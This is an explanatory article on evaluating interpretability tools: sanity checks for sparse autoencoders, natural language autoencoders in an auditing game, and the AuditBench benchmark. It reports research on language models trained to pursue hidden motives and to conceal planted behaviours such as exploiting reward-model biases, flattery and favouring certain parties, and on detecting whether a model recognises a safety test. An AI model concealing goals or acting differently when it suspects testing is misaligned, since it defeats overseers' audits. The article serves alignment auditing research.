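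The team also gave the saliency methods images that already contained the trigger, which a real investigator would not have. Casper and colleagues tested nine other methods that work without such images, by generating pictures of what sets off a given answer. For each method, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from these pictures, choosing among eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even the best methods averaged below 50%, less than 43% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. No method succeeded with triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

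### SAEs on data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) borrowed the title of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* from the saliency study and similarly asked whether an SAE that gets good scores has learned the features that the target model uses.

They began with artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

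$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i \, c_i \, f_i ,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at once. They then trained four SAE designs with the right dictionary size and the right average number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real model. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest dictionary entry.

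In the easier setting, all the features were equally common. TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of entries for every activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8 in the BatchTopK dictionary.

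In the harder setting, some features were present in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 316,000. This spread is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%.

An SAE can rebuild activations well with the wrong features because 3,200 directions overlap a great deal in 100 dimensions, and many combinations of 20 of them come close to the same point. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the SAE found the true combination. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its stricter limit allows fewer alternatives.

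The share of features recovered also understates how well the SAEs would do on typical data, because all four found mainly the most common features. Based on the frequencies in the study, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that recovered exactly those 43% would cover almost all of typical data, but it would be a poor tool for finding rare, dangerous behaviour, which is one of the things people want SAEs for.

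### SAEs with random parts

For real activations there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had been prevented from learning part of what an SAE normally learns. They restricted either the encoder, which determines when each entry is active, or the decoder, which holds the entries' directions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder.
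- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, so chance largely determines which texts activate each entry. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained all of these on the same text as the ordinary SAEs, mostly with activations from the small Gemma-2-2B model. The dictionaries had 73,728 entries.

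The frozen versions scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is the accuracy on a detection test like the one in the section on GPT-2's neurons. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the SAE entry that best separates two classes. Guessing gets 0.5 on both. The editing test replaces some of the SAE entries for a statement about Paris with those from Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

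No single frozen SAE achieved all three of these results. The table gives the scores for the BatchTopK design on one layer of Gemma.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline result uses the best frozen version for each test. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but falls behind on probing.

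The team also repeated the comparison on another layer of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with two SAE designs and five frozen versions of each. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per version, a gap that isn't significant is weak evidence that two versions are equally good. So the frozen SAEs came surprisingly close to the fully trained ones, but the paper's word "match" is too strong.

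### An empty method, a blind metric or a substitute that learns

A near-tie between a trained SAE and a partly random one has at least three possible explanations, and the results contain evidence on each. Training may add little, in which case the method has little value. The tests may be unable to detect what training adds. Or the partly random SAE may have learned a good deal despite its random parts.

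The soft-frozen decoder is the clearest case of a substitute that can still learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions coming within the allowed distance of a given true feature is practically zero, about one in $10^{315}$. But a direction doesn't have to match a feature to carry information about it. If the starting direction is $d_0$ and the true feature is $f$, at right angles to it, the constraint allows

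$$d = 0.8 \, d_0 + 0.6 \, f ,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Every entry can therefore lean strongly towards a feature of its choice, and the encoder is free to learn as usual. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the largest possible similarity by this reasoning fell from 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. These are small drops, so the freedom to move doesn't explain everything, but the soft-frozen decoder is not a null baseline.

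For the other two versions, it matters which part of the SAE a test uses. Probing and automatic interpretability depend only on when entries are active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder trainable, so that version's good probing score is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems. The version with a frozen encoder is the right comparison. It did much worse on interpretability, where only about 30% of its entries scored above 0.7, while fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90. On probing it scored 0.638, which still keeps 62% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

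That 62% has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on SAEs. Each entry of a frozen encoder responds to a random direction in Gemma's activations, which already contain a lot of information about the text. Among 73,728 random directions, some will line up with almost any concept, and labelled examples make it possible to pick them out. So the frozen encoder removes most of what the SAE learned but keeps what Gemma learned. A high score for it means that an SAE's score on this test can come from what Gemma learned rather than from what the SAE learned.

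The editing test does the least to distinguish trained SAEs from frozen ones. One frozen SAE for Llama collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly 0.5, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A failed SAE can probably score this high because an edit that does nothing preserves every other fact, which earns about half the points. On the deeper Gemma layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the trained SAEs. Describing 0.49 as "96% as good" as 0.51 is misleading because both scores are close to what an edit that does nothing would earn.

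Training clearly improved reconstruction and interpretability, and usually improved the other scores, so the results don't support the idea that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude more narrowly that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and the results do support that. They describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each test separately.

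### Which SAE scores can be trusted

Many of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running each test five times on the same SAE, tracking the scores of several SAEs during training, and comparing scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

The repeated runs show how large a gap has to be before it means anything. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the smallest reliable difference between two single scores is

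$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93 \, s .$$

For probing with one entry, the gap needed to tell two SAEs apart was 0.035 on the Gemma layer that Korznikov and colleagues used most. Their headline gap between trained and frozen SAEs on that test was about 0.03. Their comparison is more precise because they averaged three training runs, but a team that trained one SAE of each kind and tested each once could not have told them apart. On a newer version of the probing test, which uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five, a gap of only 0.004 is enough.

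Two tests had more serious problems. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the SAE entries most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the entries most relevant to one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. When the tests deleted 500 entries, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse.

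Chanin also tested a perfect SAE, built on artificial data with the true features as its dictionary and the correct activations. No trained SAE should beat it on a sensible test, but at the standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Probing did better, and its scores generally rose with the accuracy of the dictionary. A test like this can identify a bad SAE, but not the better of two good ones. When the probe could use 16 dictionary entries, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on recognising a single feature, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

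SAEBench performed worst at the task researchers mostly use it for, which is choosing between similar designs. Chanin trained four close variants three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error was also the steadiest score over training, but Korznikov and colleagues could learn little from this kind of score about whether an SAE had found the true features.

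### Scores that separate trained SAEs from untrained ones

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for scores that pass a simpler check. They compared trained SAEs for image models with an untrained, randomly weighted SAE and with random activations. The last two are much closer to true null baselines than the frozen versions are.

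Their first score uses photos that people have labelled with details such as "striped belly". For each detail, a search procedure finds up to three SAE entries that are active on the right photos, and the score is the F1 of the match. The second score tests whether those entries respond to the detail itself. The team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast. The entries matched to the added detail should switch on and those matched to the removed detail should switch off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in activity, which can be negative, the score is

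$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

The matching score dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and for random activations, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both. Some established scores did not drop in this way. One, which measures whether the images that activate an entry resemble each other, hardly changed between the three conditions, although its designers meant it for single entries rather than whole SAEs. Another, which measures whether similar images stay close together in the SAE's representation, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This is not very surprising, since random projections tend to preserve distances, but a researcher who picked SAEs by this score would choose the untrained one.

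Klotz and colleagues also found that the untrained SAE's matching score rises with the size of its dictionary, because more entries make a chance match more likely. To keep size alone from making an SAE look more interpretable, they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also trained linear probes on the original activations as a ceiling, and every SAE scored well below it. For TopK SAEs on bird photos, the matching score mostly rose with dictionary size, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply, so many of the extra matches were probably coincidences.

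Both scores need human labels, and TAPAScore also needs carefully edited images, which would be hard to produce for many of the concepts in a language model. Klotz and colleagues showed that the scores separate trained SAEs from completely untrained ones, but didn't test SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder, which are a stronger baseline. If these frozen versions scored well below trained SAEs on TAPAScore, that would be better evidence that training finds real features than any of the near-ties on SAEBench.

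## Natural language autoencoders in an auditing game

With a sparse autoencoder, someone has to work out what each dictionary entry represents, and the resulting labels are often wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Anthropic, introduced a method whose output is already in English. This method is the auditing tool from the first section, which clearly outperforms other tools but has a low win rate.

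### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which the team makes from copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, just under 500 tokens long at most. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to compute the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

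$$\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with the reconstructor's accuracy as its reward, so it becomes more likely to produce descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't reward readable English or true statements. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. One model learns to turn activations into these summaries, and the other learns to turn the summaries back into activations. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. An NLA's output reads like an account of thoughts partly because Claude wrote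 the examples that way, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2} .$$

This score is normalised so that predicting the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6–0.8. When they had only been trained to imitate summaries of the text, before any training on reconstruction, they typically scored 0.3–0.4, about half of their final score.

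The team also checked whether the descriptions contain facts that the activation should encode, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions contained these facts more often as training went on, though one of these scores rose only from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that read the whole input would probably do well on all of these checks, so they used the checks only to compare NLAs with one another. They used an auditing game to compare NLAs with rival methods.

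### The hidden motive

The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Sam Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 for an earlier version of the game. Its motive concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues first trained the target on documents about a fictional Oxford study, according to which all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for recipes with chocolate and against telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

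Three of the four research teams that first played the game found the motive. But earlier successes had depended on access to the target's training data, which included the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could find the motive without that data.

Their auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know the paper describing the game. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. Each run ended with a report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. The agent won only if its report established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for instance by naming the Oxford study. It lost if it noticed the chocolate and the absence of doctors but not what connected them.

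In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, saw chocolate in the answer and ran the NLA over the response. The NLA sometimes described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without access to training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The ratio of these rates has no upper limit, because the lower rate could be anything down to zero.

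The announcement's text does not give the number of runs behind these rates, which affects whether their confidence intervals overlap. With 30 runs per condition, 4 wins in one condition and 0 in the other would give overlapping 95% Wilson intervals of 5–30% and 0–11%. With 200 runs per condition, 26 and 5 wins would give separate intervals of 9–18% and 1–6%.

### What the lead depends on

The size of the lead depends first on whether the agent can search the training data. Agents that could search all of it, including data from the later training stages, won more often with an NLA than without one. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the made-up documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. Agents did worse with the full data because they tended to assume the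 fault came from later training and searched mainly there.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a personal commentary on the method, argues that the headline number uses the comparison most favorable to NLAs. It is right about the number, but there is a good reason to withhold the data. In a real model, the harmful documents may be very rare, or the fault may not come from any particular documents. Any such documents are also unlikely to state the motive as plainly as a fictional study of reward-model biases does. Searching the data is unusually easy in the game, so the condition without data may be closer to a real audit, even for a developer who has all the data.

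The SAE was also at a disadvantage. Bricken and colleagues had found that agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on a corpus without the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the NLA on generic text, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, whose weights had already learned about the Oxford study. This advantage is legitimate, because a developer could do the same with any model it owns. However, it makes the descriptions harder to interpret, since a mention of reward-model biases could come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own weights. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was never trained on the documents, would provide a null baseline. If the verbaliser mentioned the biases just as often there, its descriptions would still show what the target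 had learned, but not what the target was using when it wrote the recipe.

The choice of layer also mattered. The winning NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that explains them. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the team tried this later layer first. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use, and the team used the later one for its other evaluations. The 12–15% success rate therefore applies to an auditor who already has a good idea of the right layer.

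The team also added a clause to the grading rubric from Bricken and colleagues, because it found that the rubric gave too little credit to reports that established the target's knowledge through its internals rather than its training data. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched theirs, and then applied it unchanged to every run. The change is reasonable, since an auditor who reads the name of the Oxford study off an activation has found the motive. The new clause applies to SAE evidence too, so it does not favour NLAs over SAEs by design. But only agents with white-box tools can benefit from it, and scoring all the reports under both rubrics would show how much of the lead comes from the clause.

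NLAs did not significantly increase a second measure, the number of odd behaviours the agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. On this evidence, someone who wants a list of a model's faults would gain little from NLAs.

Finally, every run had the same target, which always had the motive. As with the planted faults in the first section, the win rate doesn't measure false alarms. It also doesn't show how well an agent with an NLA would find a different motive.

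### Ten runs instead of one

An agent that wins 13% of the time can simply try again. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n .$$

For ten runs at 13%, this gives $1 - 0.87^{10}$, or 75%. At 3%, it gives 26%.

| Runs | At least one right report, 13% | At least one right report, 3% | At least two, 13% | At least two, 3% |
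|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3% | – | – |
| 5 | 50% | 14% | 13% | 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 26% | 38% | 3% |
| 20 | 94% | 46% | 75% | 12% |

Repeated runs make the tool look much better in absolute terms, but its lead over the rival shrinks from more than fourfold to about threefold at ten runs. An auditor can rely on these figures only if two conditions hold.

The first condition is that the runs are independent. If ten agents read each other's notes, one early mistake can mislead them all. Even agents that start afresh share a language model and its habits, such as the assumption that faults come from later training. The win rate measured on the game's one target already includes the effect of those habits, but on a new model they could make every run fail. Suppose an NLA reads the right layer in half of all models, where 26% of runs win, and the wrong layer in the other half, where none do.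 The average win rate is still 13%, but the chance of at least one win in ten runs on a randomly chosen model is only 48%, and more runs could not raise it above 50%.

The second condition is that someone can recognise the right report. Ten runs at 13% produce on average 1.3 right reports and 8.7 wrong ones. A real auditor, unlike the grader in the game, doesn't know the answer, and picking one of the ten reports at random would succeed only 13% of the time. The auditor could look for agreement between reports. If wrong reports never agree with each other, the right answer stands out whenever at least two agents find it, which happens in 38% of sets of ten runs. But agents with the same habits may well agree on a wrong answer. It is better to test each report, for example by checking whether the target shows other biases that the proposed motive would predict. Whether this is worthwhile depends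 on how much work the checks take, which a later section discusses.

In an earlier experiment, running more agents helped much less than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game in 2025, with different agents and tools. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often failing because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. This was a large gain, but the formula gives 43% for just four independent runs with a perfect judge. The 13% is not comparable with the 12–15% for NLAs, because the auditor, tools and rubric all changed in between.

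### False claims in the explanations

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. One description of a short rhyme about a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured confabulation by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about that text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

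An NLA's claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than its claims about names, quotations and other details. The false details were usually still related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several positions in a text were also more likely to be true.

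The reconstructor is a poor test of whether a particular claim is true, even though a false claim should not help it rebuild the activation. The team deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the subject also helped, and the results for individual texts were noisy.

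Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes rather than single claims, giving more weight to what recurs, and confirming findings with an independent method. This approach worked when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Repeated references to Russian in the NLA's descriptions led the team to find faulty training data.

However, the team could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors use NLAs for claims about motives and plans, which they have nothing to check against, and nobody knows whether themes are also more reliable than details in those claims. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems. Activations at neighbouring positions come from nearly the same text, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so it can repeat one mistake many times.

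### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model has recognised a safety test without mentioning it. In one test, Claude has the chance to blackmail an engineer. In one transcript, it declined and gave no hint of suspicion, but an NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In its announcement, Anthropic reports this kind of awareness 16% of the time on a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of real conversations.

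To get these figures, the team picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The result depends heavily on the number of tokens. Suppose each description has a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, independently of the others. With 50 tokens, 26% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. For the same model, the figure would be 6% with 10 tokens and 45% with 100.

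Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this aggregation is arbitrary and that the measure is "best read as a relative metric" for comparing tests or conditions. A score of 26% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 26% of the time. On the blackmail test, fewer transcripts were flagged from the NLA's output than from the model's own words. As a rough noise level, the team used the result for ordinary coding sessions, where the NLA flagged 2 of 50, both of them conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, but the 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 50 is 1% to 13%, so rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence.

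The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. The measure fell or stayed level when the team rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered the other way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they object that this could be a response to artificial wording or benchmark format rather than a belief about being tested, since such a response would change in the same way under the same manipulations. Researchers could separate these explanations by using prompts that look artificial but clearly come from a real user, and tests that look entirely natural.

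### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that the training objective doesn't ensure accurate descriptions. A description can give the reconstructor enough information to recover the right activation while misdescribing what that activation does. A high FVE can't rule this out, because FVE compares the reconstructed activation with the original and doesn't check the description's claims.

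They contrast NLAs with experiments that test an explanation by intervening on the model. When Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for "Texas" became active. When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the model would probably have given some other answer.

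Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run interventions of this kind. At the end of the line about the carrot, the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 would finish the rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then finished the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

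In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering in a random direction. Because the edit did not mention odd numbers, the team took the result as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the edit may instead have acted like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. Either way, the descriptions contain information that can affect the model's behaviour. But the success of a few edits does not show that the other claims in a description are true, and the number experiment was fragile enough that the team could not easily reproduce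 it through Anthropic's public interface.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this distinction on one publicly released NLA. The reconstructor, acting as the reader, was given several candidate descriptions of an activation and had to rank the true one highest by comparing each with the real activation. The true description ranked highest in all 320 comparisons when the other descriptions were of activations from other conversations. When the alternative was a fluent copy with one claim made false, the true description ranked highest only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

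The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. On a normalised scale, the NLA scores 100% on the first test and about 20% on the second. A paper that reported only the first test would make the method appear to need no further work.

The reconstructor has two advantages over the human it stands in for. It trained alongside the verbaliser, and it can compare each description with the real activation, which no human can read. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true one, although such descriptions often contain errors. If the claim he replaced was already false, both versions were equally wrong on that point and the original had no advantage, which would pull the result towards 50%. He also tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, which a human could do without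 an NLA.

### Reusing and repairing the method

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Auditors will therefore want to reuse an NLA when someone fine-tunes the model it was made for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, but their descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of positions.

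This percentage is more useful than the similar-looking win rate in the auditing game, because a transcript has many positions and a word that appears at one in five of them is easy to notice. But the transcript also contains the target's hints, and a person who read about tides and moonlight would guess "moon" without access to activations. The percentage alone therefore does not show that white-box access helped. The relevant baseline is a language model that reads the same hints.

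Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Subtracting should remove most of what the two models have in common, including much of the ordinary content of the text. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models tested, and further reinforcement learning on such differences improved recovery on models not used in that training. The approach suits an auditor who has a trusted earlier version of the same model, but it would not help with a fault already present in that version.

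Other proposed repairs aim to reduce the false claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards a description for distinguishing true accounts from closely matched false ones, and evaluating NLAs on the same task. Both proposals need examples of true and false descriptions, which are easiest to produce for claims about the input text. A verbaliser could learn to stop inventing quotations but still invent motives, so any repair should also be tested on models with planted motives and on models without them.

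## AuditBench: interpretability tools against prompting

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in February, has 56 targets, while the auditing game in the last section had only one. It also compares the white-box tools with stronger alternatives, including improved ways of prompting the target. The best of these prompting methods beat every white-box tool.

### The targets and the investigator

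The team made the targets by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

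The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The team then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method fine-tuned a model on answers with the confessions edited out, and the stronger one also trained it away from the original confessions. In the March announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this training and about 2% after the stronger method. The fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two concealment methods give 56 models.

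The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also gets one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to at most ten predictions, and a second model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. AuditBench ran every configuration 16 times on every target, for a total of 896 runs per configuration. A tool's uplift is its score minus the score for chat alone.

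Five of the tools are white-box: an SAE, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about an activation) and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation into the words the model would predict from it. The black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target or draws text from it, for instance by having the target continue a piece of writing instead of answering as an assistant. Three of the black-box tools also come in a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results.

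### Prompting wins

The three highest scores all went to scaffolded black-box tools.

| Agent's tools | Success rate | Uplift over chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% | – |
| Best scaffolded tool | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Second scaffolded tool | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Third scaffolded tool | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| One of the two steering tools | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The order of the top three is uncertain, despite the many runs, because there are only 14 behaviours. A tool that went from never finding one behaviour to always finding it would gain 7.1 points, more than the 4.8-point gap between first and second place. The lead over chat alone is too large to come from one or two behaviours.

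White-box tools helped on one group of targets, the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. In the other groups, they made little difference or lowered it slightly, at worst to 3.8 points below chat alone on average. On transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training, nine of the 12 tools, including black-box ones, did worse than chat alone, and the best gained only 2.1 points.

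One target in the favourable group expresses scepticism about AI regulation when users discuss specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because features related to AI governance led it to ask the target about AI policy. The SAE result would make an impressive case study on its own, but the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two scaffolded black-box tools. No white-box tool helped on the models that favour Anthropic researchers. With one scaffolded tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on the two versions with weaker concealment training, after the target produced text in which users mentioned working at Anthropic.

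The regulation sceptic was also one of 12 models on which the team developed and tuned the tools. All 12 had the weaker concealment training, and six were in the group where white-box tools helped, so some of the gain in that group may come from tuning. Separate averages for the eight behaviours that the team did not use for tuning would help show how much.

This comparison may not meet the conditions for fairness in the section on simpler methods. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracles each returned a fixed set of results, computed from 50 general prompts, whatever the agent suspected. A behaviour with a narrow trigger may leave few traces in activations from such prompts. The scaffolded tools, by contrast, used hints from the agent to write new prompts. A closer comparison would run the white-box tools on prompts written for the agent's current hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues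 put considerable work into filtering the white-box output, and they expect that further work on all the tools could raise the scores. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about which of these tools to use, but weaker evidence about how much a model's internals can help an auditor.

### Good evidence that the agent could not use

Running the full agent is expensive, so the team developed its tools using cheaper tests without it. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten predictions. In the other, a judge that knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output would point an auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but helped the agent little or not at all. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

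In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the target continue raw text, it never used the tool. The scaffolded version of this tool reliably brings out some behaviours in document-trained models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those same behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Much of the value of scaffolding seems to be that the agent gets a hundred varied attempts each time it decides to use the tool.

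A noisy tool can also distract the agent from an approach that was working. Models steered towards honesty often admit to misalignment they don't have, and the agent follows up these false confessions. On the group of targets where white-box tools did best on average, the agent scored 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone. Black-box tools can also distract the agent. Petri, an automated auditor that tries a standard list of scenarios, lowered the agent's score by 5 points on the same targets. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

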